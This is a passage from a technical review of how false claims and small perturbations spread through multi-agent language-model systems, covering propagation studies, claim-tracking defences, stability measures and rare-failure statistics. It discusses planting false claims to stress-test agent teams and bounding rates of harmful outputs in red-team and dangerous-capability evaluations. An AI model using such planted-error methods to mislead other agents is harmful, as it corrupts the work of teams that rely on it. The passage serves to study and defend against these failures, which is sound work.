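In star-shaped teams, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. An error that began at the hub infected 100% of the agents in both LangGraph and CrewAI, while one that began with a worker infected 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. In a team of four, a single worker that kept the error would account for 25%, so even the worker where the error began often seems not to have kept it.

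The model explains only part of this gap. In a star with three workers, an error at the hub starts the growing pattern 1.7 times as strongly as an error at a worker, but the measured infection rates differ by factors of 10 and 6. Hubs probably ignore or replace much of what workers report, while workers treat the hub's messages as instructions. The model cannot represent that difference because it uses a single β for all links.

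Suppose each of four agents introduces an error of this kind in 1% of tasks. In a mesh where every error reaches everyone, an agent relies on a false claim in about 4% of tasks. In a star that behaves like LangGraph, the rate is 1.3%, with 1% from errors at the hub and 0.3% from errors at the three workers combined. The hub accounts for more than three-quarters of that rate, so its messages are the first ones to check. The 1% is an assumption because the researchers chose the error and its starting point in these controlled tests, so operators cannot use the results to estimate how often cascades occur in systems that people use.

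Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion about central agents. They made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old models, and tested the systems on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones (where all agents talk to one another) and 23.7% in linear ones.

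But the faulty agent in the hierarchical systems was always a worker, such as a debater or a solver, and never the judge above it. A star also resists errors that start with a worker, so the two studies agree. When Huang and colleagues instead made an agent that assigns tasks faulty, the programming score was lower than with a faulty worker, at 25.3 against 29.3 in one system and 22.0 against 26.8 in another. These differences are much smaller than the gap between hub and worker in LangGraph, perhaps because a competent programmer can sometimes write working code from a wrong task description.

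The ranking of the three structures is tentative. On three of the four tasks, the comparison includes only one linear and one flat system, so the differences could come from those particular systems. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the hierarchical structure, with a drop of 5.5% in its results but drops of 9.2% and 12.1% in its conclusion.

Planted errors occasionally improved the outcome. In one programming task, a second agent noticed an obvious planted mistake and asked for a correction, and the first agent then fixed both that mistake and an older one. Obvious errors can prompt a check that subtle errors would not. Most systems also coped better with code that broke the rules of the programming language than with code that ran but did the wrong thing.

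### Can a chain also correct errors?

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors became less common as answers passed along a chain of agents. The main experiment had 500 runs, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split every answer into individual claims and scored each from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and a language model as judge.

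In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, a separate measure, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. In the two-agent chains, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790.

Accuracy was lower even though there were fewer unsupported claims, partly because later agents removed material. From one agent to the next, 35% of the claims were corrected, 19% became less wrong, 21% stayed wrong, and 7% became worse. Another 11% disappeared, and in 4% of cases a later agent damaged or needlessly removed a claim that had been right. An answer with fewer claims leaves less to criticize but may also tell the reader less.

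The fall in the score also combines the effects of position in the chain and of the model in that position. Each model's overall average equals the average for its position down to the last published digit, so GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote third. In other chains, where GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, compared with an average of 0.418 when it wrote first. Reading earlier answers thus lowered the same model's score by about 0.09. The rest of the 0.15 fall probably reflects the choice of the last model.

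These findings are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. An average over all errors can fall while one harmful error spreads to the whole group. For example, if an answer contains ten false claims and the chain removes four of them, the average falls by 40%, but any of the other six may have reached every agent.

Whether an error spreads also depends on the kind of claim. A model can use its training to detect a mistake about photosynthesis, but not to detect that a codeword is unwanted or that a company has moved its data. At β = 0.92, a claim has about an 85% chance of surviving two handovers in a chain. The figures of Jamshidi and colleagues imply that only about 8% of claims would remain equally wrong or become worse at both handovers, if the two are independent. Errors are therefore most likely to spread in claims that the other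 agents cannot check, such as private facts, recent changes and the output of tools that only one agent can use.

### One misinformed agent among three

Some questions fall between a codeword and common knowledge, in that a model can often answer them but a misleading text can change its answer. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on such questions, using commonsense reasoning, moral judgement and multi-step factual tasks. None of the agents tried to deceive the others, but some had read a false passage.

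A false passage about the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant or empty passages usually changed accuracy by no more than 6 points, so the harm came from the false content, not the extra text. The style of the false passage, such as rumour or propaganda, made little difference.

In the debates, three copies of one model discussed a question for up to five turns. To test whether discussion helped, Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a majority vote among three copies that never communicated, with the same number having read the false passage. Without this comparison, a debate with one misinformed agent looks robust because the other two outvote it.

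With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On moral judgement, debates that ended in a vote were 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points better than the silent vote for GLM and GPT-OSS, while Llama improved only on some tasks. The passage does not mislead every copy every time, so discussion probably gives the copies that resist it a chance to persuade the rest. When all three agents had read the passage, debates still scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent that had not read it.

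The misinformed agent spread its answer mainly because it disagreed more often. It contradicted a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. Agents that disagreed with it were no more likely to adopt its answer than the answer of any other dissenter. Speaking order also had a strong effect. Others adopted the false answer in 24% to 62% of cases when the misinformed agent spoke last in a turn, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Two teams with the same communication graph can therefore differ greatly in how easily an error spreads, and a constant β does not capture this difference.

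How a group decides should depend on how many members are likely to be misinformed. Becker and colleagues also tested a consensus rule under which the last speaker's final answer counts as the group's. With one misinformed agent, voting was 6 to 13 points better than this rule on moral judgement for all three models, mainly because the misinformed agent sometimes spoke last. When all three agents were misinformed, the consensus rule was as good as voting or better. Designers rarely know in advance how many agents will be misinformed, but if all agents read the same document or search results, one false source misinforms them all, and the case with three misinformed agents is the relevant one.

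### Do teams multiply errors by 17?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. They compared single agents with four types of team in 260 configurations, using models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, planning and software engineering.

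These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that agents produced while working. They do not count wrong answers. On average, single agents succeeded in 46.6% of tasks and independent teams in 37.0%, so the failure rate rose from 53.4% to 63.0%, a factor of 1.2. It could not have risen 17-fold, because even a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often as a single agent.

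The independent agents exchanged no messages, and a program joined their answers without comparing them, so the amplification factor of 17.2 is also not evidence that one agent misled another. In the statistical analysis by Kim and colleagues, the amplification factor did not significantly predict performance once other measures of coordination were included (p = 0.658).

The type of task had a much larger effect. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%, since several agents could examine different documents at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the same kind of team lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A team can do much worse than a single agent without any false claim spreading, so testers cannot identify a cascade from a fall in performance alone and have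 to follow particular claims from agent to agent.

### Stopping a claim before others read it

Xie and colleagues turn this kind of tracking into a defence. A program sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims that it has already confirmed. It then does one of three things:

- If the record supports a claim, the program passes it on.
- If the record contradicts a claim, the program returns the message to its author with the evidence and asks for a correction.
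- If the record does neither, the program treats the claim as uncertain. In the fast mode it passes the claim on with a label saying so. In the balanced mode it first checks uncertain claims from agents in central positions, and in the strict mode it checks all of them.

The researchers tested this on three frameworks by planting one false claim per run. On average across all settings, the final result was free of the claim in 89% of runs in the fast mode, 93% in the balanced mode and 94% in the strict mode. In the worst setting, LangGraph in the fast mode under one type of attack, the figure was 58.3%. When the researchers asked each agent to review its own message before sending it, the final result was free of the claim in 32% of runs.

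A defence can also prevent infection by stopping agents from producing usable results. One guard that checked whole messages kept 79% of final results free of the false claim, but only 11% were both uninfected and usable. With claim tracking, 88% to 93% were both. Claim tracking needed more computation, using about 21,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per usable, uninfected result in its fast mode and 58,000 in its strict mode, compared with 13,000 for self-review.

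These success rates may not hold for other tasks. The checks relied partly on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and an operator may have no such reference for the facts that matter. If the program confirms a false claim, it will also forward every later message that agrees with the claim and may reject correct ones.

Detecting a false claim does little good if the other agents still read it. When Xie and colleagues switched off the blocking but kept the detection, the share of uninfected results fell to 3.1%, hardly better than the 2.2% with no defence at all. Similarly, Becker and colleagues added an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, and it never improved accuracy. The agents had already stated their answers, so the criticism came too late to change the discussion. This differs from the problem of the late verifier, whose corrections cause oscillations.

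Intervening earlier worked better. Huang and colleagues added an inspector that read and corrected every message before delivery, and also told all agents to challenge what they received. In one programming team with a linear structure, a faulty agent had lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The two measures together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. Each measure also helped on its own.

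The easiest safeguard is a one-sentence warning in the prompt that the extra information may be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task that Becker and colleagues tested, by up to 18 points with voting. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. It helped less when only one agent was misinformed, because the other two often outvoted that agent anyway.

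Such measures can limit the spread of an error even when they don't push a group below the threshold βρ = δ. With claim tracking, the fitted β fell from 0.42 to between 0.04 and 0.07 in a LangGraph star, and from 0.26 to 0.05 in an AutoGen mesh. Because the fitted δ was zero, all these groups were still above the threshold, and under the model the claim would eventually reach every agent. In the tests it reached only 4% to 18% of them. At these values, a claim's spread grows by 7% to 15% per round and takes five to ten rounds to double, and a team may have finished its task by then. If the number of rounds is known, a designer can instead run the full equation for that many rounds, once for each agent where an error might start.

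## Measuring stability when the equations are unknown

The infection equation predicts a cascade only if its β and δ are right for the team, and many groups of agents have no trustworthy equation. A tester can still run the group, change something and watch what happens.

### The perturbation test

The basic test compares two runs from the same starting point. In one of them, the tester alters a single output of one agent and then leaves the group alone. Three numbers describe how the runs differ:

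- The peak deviation is the largest difference at any time.
- The recovery time is the number of rounds until the difference stays below a chosen tolerance.
- The final difference is what remains at the end.

In the warehouse loop, agent 1's single misreading caused a peak deviation of 180 parts. The recovery time was ten rounds for a tolerance of 5 parts, and the final difference was zero. Under pure averaging, the final difference was 45 parts.

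The tester has to repeat the test with larger errors, including some larger than any on record, because a system can recover from a small error but not from a larger one. The loop with limited correction, for example, returns from a deviation of 4 but not from one of 6.

The runs must also be long enough to show delayed failures. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) compares clean and altered runs of agents that solve scientific problems over many turns. For one kind of alteration, 94% of the resulting failures appeared at once. For another, 74% appeared only after at least two further turns, when an agent reused the affected information.

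The same design works for outdated information. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) keeps the environment the same and changes only what the agent observes, by replacing current information with an older version or removing it. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) adds a third run in which the tester restores the altered part. If the problem then disappears, the alteration probably caused it.

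### Separating the change from chance

Two runs of a language-model group usually differ even if nobody alters anything, so the tester needs pairs of unaltered runs as a control. If two unaltered runs are 0.30 apart on average after ten rounds, and an altered run is 0.32 from an unaltered one, most of the 0.32 is due to chance.

Sharing random numbers between the two runs of a pair reduces this noise. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the formula for the average difference over M pairs, where Y₀ and Y₁ are the outcomes without and with the change:

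variance = (Var Y₀ + Var Y₁ − 2 Cov(Y₀, Y₁)) / M

If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 and the two runs in each pair are independent, estimating their mean difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes 800 pairs. Using the same random numbers in both runs reduces this to 80 pairs if it raises their correlation to 0.9.

Reusing a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, does not guarantee this. If the altered run makes one extra random draw, every later event gets a different number than it got in the original run. Buffalo and colleagues instead tie each number to a particular event, such as "agent 3 replies in round 7". Without such matching, simulations overstate how often a small change has large, chaos-like effects, according to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024).

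A language model may produce different text even when it is run again with the same seed. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) reports a replay that diverged from the original run despite matching seeds, because the graphics processors did not repeat their calculations exactly. A tester who can't control this variation has to run many altered and unaltered copies of the system and compare the two sets.

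### The Lyapunov exponent

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast two almost identical runs separate. If d(t) is the distance between them after t rounds, then

λ = (1/t) ln(d(t)/d(0)),

for a very small d(0) and a large t. The warehouse loop has an exponent of ln 0.8, or −0.22, so differences die out. The two pricing programs have an exponent of ln 1.1, or about 0.095.

Chaos requires more than a positive exponent, because the pricing programs simply run away. In a chaotic system, the values stay within limits while nearby paths keep separating. A standard example is the rule x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)), which keeps x between 0 and 1. Two runs that start at 0.200 and 0.201 have these distances over the first seven rounds:

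0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.009, 0.015, 0.040, 0.021, 0.080

The distance grew 80-fold over seven rounds, which gives an estimate of ln 80 / 7 = 0.63. The exact exponent is ln 2, or 0.69. The distance shrank in one round, so a single round doesn't give a reliable estimate. The distance also can't exceed 1, so including later rounds would make the estimate too low.

### Five-agent committees

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) applied this idea to committees of language models in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, which first appeared as *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*. In each of 12 scenarios, on subjects such as immigration, health and climate, five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and each scored three options in every round. They calculated the exponent as the slope of the logarithm of the average distance between runs, from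 round 3 to round 20.

One set of experiments ran the committee on Qwen2.5-7B with settings that removed chance, so exact repeats gave identical results. The researchers reworded or reformatted the scenario in 19 ways that kept its meaning. The committees' preferences diverged in nearly all scenarios, and the final recommendation often changed. Agents that judged once, without discussion, were often less sensitive to these changes.

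In the other set, the researchers repeated identical prompts on commercial models at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. The table gives the exponents for one health scenario and, in brackets, the growth in distance they imply over the 17 rounds.

| Committee | No assigned roles | Assigned roles |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of GPT-4.1-mini | 0.022 (1.5-fold) | 0.054 (2.5-fold) |
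| Five different models | 0.095 (5-fold) | 0.052 (2.4-fold) |

Committees with roles and committees with mixed models each diverged faster, but committees with both diverged no faster than those with roles alone. The mixed committee used models from four companies, so its higher figure may partly reflect more randomness in the models' answers rather than stronger amplification. Shortening the agents' memory from 15 earlier arguments to 3 reduced divergence in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it, which suggests that reusing old arguments helps differences grow.

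### Can 20 rounds establish chaos?

Shimao and colleagues say that they have not proved chaos, and their exponents would be weak evidence for it. Growth of 1.5-fold to 5-fold is too little to tell an exponential curve from other curves. If the preferences wandered at random, the distance between runs would grow like √t, and the same fitting method would give an exponent of 0.051, almost exactly the figure for both committees with roles.

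Randomness can't explain the results of the experiments with exact repeats, but in those experiments the altered wording stayed in the material that agents received every round. The runs therefore differed in input throughout, not only in their starting state. Under these conditions, a stable loop that multiplies every deviation by 0.9 would also appear unstable. The constant difference in input moves the two runs apart towards a fixed distance, and the method gives about 0.06.

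A committee with several stable outcomes could also produce a positive exponent. Two runs that start on opposite sides of the boundary between two basins of attraction separate quickly and then settle. Several stable outcomes would fit other findings better than chaos does. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that when a model debates with itself, the conversation moves towards a stable region that depends more on the model than on the topic. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), researchers repeatedly inserted unrelated text over 200 rounds, which displaced the agents only temporarily, though there were only three runs. Pokharel and Dantu found that discussions settled within the range of the agents' estimated anchors.

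A stronger test would make a single tiny change and track the resulting difference for longer. At an exponent of 0.054, a difference of 0.001 needs about 115 rounds to reach 0.5. Halving the initial difference should then add about 13 rounds.

Even this test is awkward to apply to language models, because text changes in whole tokens. *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed small changes inside a reasoning model. The difference between two runs could shrink while both chose the same tokens, then jumped when one token differed, so no single exponent described the whole process well.

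Two of the committee researchers, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), have since replayed a committee exactly, except that they disturbed the model's internal state while it produced one token. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, they report that the text changed within the next ten tokens in 11.8% of 5,120 trials where the model's two best options were nearly tied, and in none of 2,560 trials where one option was clearly ahead.

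The researchers followed 15 of the changed replies to the end of the discussion. All 15 left a lasting difference in the text, but only four affected a preference or the decision, and three of these changed the final decision. Because the researchers selected these cases, three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a changed reply changes the decision. The cases do show that one changed token can alter a committee's decision, which matters to anyone relying on that decision even if the committee is not chaotic.

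### Diagnostics for agents that learn

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured stability while agents trained with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. Two agents played four simple games, and three agents learned to spread out over several landmarks. The researchers estimated the Lyapunov exponent from the record of each run by finding moments when the agents' parameters were nearly the same and measuring how quickly the parameters separated afterwards.

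They also measured how widely the agents' parameters varied, plotted when the agents returned to earlier states, and estimated the dimension of the region the agents visited. A dimension near 0 indicates a resting point, and one near 1 indicates a cycle. A fractional value above 1 can indicate chaos.

The exponent was about zero in every setting except matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In that game, the exponent was 0.039 and the dimension was 1.15. These values suggest chaos by the paper's own definitions, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues read them as cycles. They are probably right, since the plots show regular returns and noise can raise both values.

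Suppose a stable agent halves its deviation every round and receives fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1. If its states at two different times happen to be 0.01 apart, the states one round later will typically be about 1 apart because the noise differs, which looks like rapid divergence. Two copies of the agent that receive the same noise would halve the distance between them every round, giving the correct exponent, −0.69.

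The diagnostics are more useful for comparing settings than for proving chaos. In matching pennies, for example, cycling weakened as agents gave more weight to future rewards. It stopped when they no longer explored at the end of training.

### What a clean record can show

None of these measurements helps much with errors too rare to appear in the test. If the chance of failure per run is p, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After N clean runs, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

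Ruling out a failure rate above one in 100,000 thus takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. At ten minutes per run, that is nearly six years on one machine or 50 hours on 1,000 machines. If one run fails, the same bound takes about 474,000 runs in total.

A smaller test can hardly distinguish one rare failure rate from another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 trials without a failure are 77% as likely at a failure rate of one in 1,000 as at one in 2,000, so such a result is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

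The rule also requires independent runs under realistic conditions. A group that runs for 300,000 rounds counts as only one run. If all the runs use the same ten tasks, they provide little evidence about other tasks.

### Extrapolating to errors nobody has seen

Measuring the size of errors, and not just counting failures, allows a tester to extrapolate. Bruce Hill's estimator of 1975 uses only the k errors above a high threshold u:

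α = k / Σ ln(x_i/u)

Suppose five of 1,000 recorded errors exceed 100, at 115, 140, 180, 250 and 500. The estimated tail index is 1.4, and the implied chance of an error above 10,000 is about eight in a million. But with five values, the standard error of the index is 0.6. The chance would be 50 in a million if the index were 1, and 0.5 in a million if it were 2.

The estimate also assumes that the power law continues beyond the largest recorded error. A limit on the agents' actions could end it sooner, and a new type of fault could make extreme errors more common. Kesten's theorem implies that the feedback loop itself may produce the tail, in which case changing the learning rate changes the tail.

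Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test prompts to forecast how likely a single model is to give a harmful answer to the worst prompt in a much larger set. They estimate this probability for each test prompt, even if it has not yet produced a harmful answer, and extrapolate from the ten highest values. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that the tail of the distribution has a particular shape and that the prompts in use resemble those in the test.

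### Making rare events happen in a simulation

A tester can also plant errors in runs. If 3,000 runs with a planted error cause no harm, at most about 0.1% of such errors are harmful. If these errors occur in at most 1% of real runs, they cause harm in at most one run in 100,000. This method takes far fewer runs than the 300,000 needed without planted errors, but the planted errors must resemble the real ones, and the bound doesn't cover types of error that the tester didn't plant. The 0.1% and 1% figures may also be wrong.

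Another method, called splitting, divides the path to a failure into stages. Suppose there are five stages, and a run has a 10% chance of passing each stage it reaches. The tester starts 1,000 runs, saves the states of the roughly 100 that pass the first stage, and starts 1,000 new runs from those states. Repeating this through all five stages takes 5,000 runs and estimates the failure probability of one in 100,000 to within about 20%. With 5,000 ordinary runs, the tester would probably see no failures.

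Splitting requires a simulator that can save and restore the state of the whole group, including the agents' memories. It also requires failures to develop in stages. With heavy-tailed errors, a single jump can skip all the stages, so splitting on the size of the deviation helps little.

Testers sometimes write the intermediate states instead of saving real ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this practice in tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. Such a test is informative only if the agent is at least as likely to succeed from the written states as from those that occur in use, and the test results can't show whether this is true.

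The conclusion also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. In one of their examples, an agent must pass four steps and fails all ten attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, its chance of completing the task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but this bound holds for only ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give a badly wrong estimate of the chance that all of them succeed. If two steps succeed exactly when the same hidden property is present, and that property is present in 1% of cases, both steps succeed in 1% of cases, but multiplying their probabilities gives 0.01%.

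### When earlier tests stop counting

All these calculations assume that every run tests the same system. If the agents keep learning, the system changes gradually over the runs, and a model update changes it all at once. If a company can test 20,000 runs a week and updates a model weekly, its bound never gets below 3/20,000, or 15 in 100,000, even after years of tests without a failure.

Older test results remain valid after an update if something limits how much the update can change the system, such as a cap on each agent's reactions. Without such a limit, the tester has to start again, perhaps with planted errors first because they need fewer runs. Adding agents can also invalidate older results. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse the biases of individual models,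 and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size.

### Who caused an extreme event?

To find which actions contributed most to an extreme event, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. They replace every action with one that experts consider safe, such as holding one's shares, and measure how much lower the risk would have been. They then divide this difference among the actions.

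Suppose two traders, A and B, both sell. Risk is 2 units above the safe run with only A's sale, 4 with only B's, and 12 with both. A's sale contributes 2 units if it is added first and 12 − 4 = 8 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average, 5, and B's is 7. The two values always add up to the total increase, and each includes half of the 6 units that arise only when both traders sell.

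In the real method, each agent's action at each step is a separate item. Ten agents over 34 steps produce 340 items, which have too many possible orders to evaluate them all, so Tang and colleagues sample 1,000 orders at random. The resulting estimates were usually very accurate in small cases where they could calculate the exact values.

Tests of the method used simulations of an economy, a stock market and a social network, with five language models and five extreme runs for each combination. Replacing the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones reduced risk by 51% to 78% in the market, 1% to 57% in the economy and 9% to 40% in the network. The method produced the largest reduction of the five methods tested in 14 of 15 comparisons, and in ten of 15 when only three actions were replaced. With Qwen-Plus in the economy, replacing three actions raised risk by 32%. The market figures for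 three actions are identical for two of the models under all five methods, which looks like a copying error.

The method's main weakness is that when it removes one action, it replays the remaining actions unchanged, even if they were responses to the removed one. If A's sale frightened B into selling, B still sells in the replay without A's sale, so B receives the blame for a sale that A provoked. The deletion test can't reveal this mistake because it replays actions in the same way.

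The scores also depend on which action is chosen as the safe one. In the market simulation the safe action is holding shares, so an agent that holds always scores zero, even if it could have stopped the crash by buying. In an event like the Flash Crash, the method would also give a score of zero to buyers who withdrew.

Two of the paper's general findings need caution. Tang and colleagues report that a few agents account for much of the risk, but they analysed only runs that ended in an extreme event, and the same agents may behave the same way in ordinary runs. They also report that the agents contributing most are often the most unstable, but they calculate both quantities from the same scores, so an agent with a few very large scores will tend to rank high on both.

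*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this kind of attribution to much larger groups. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) is more practical for someone who wants to prevent a failure from recurring. It replays the failed run with different changes to find the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented the failure. If either of two changes would have been enough, it reports both, whereas a Shapley ranking would not show that either alone is enough.
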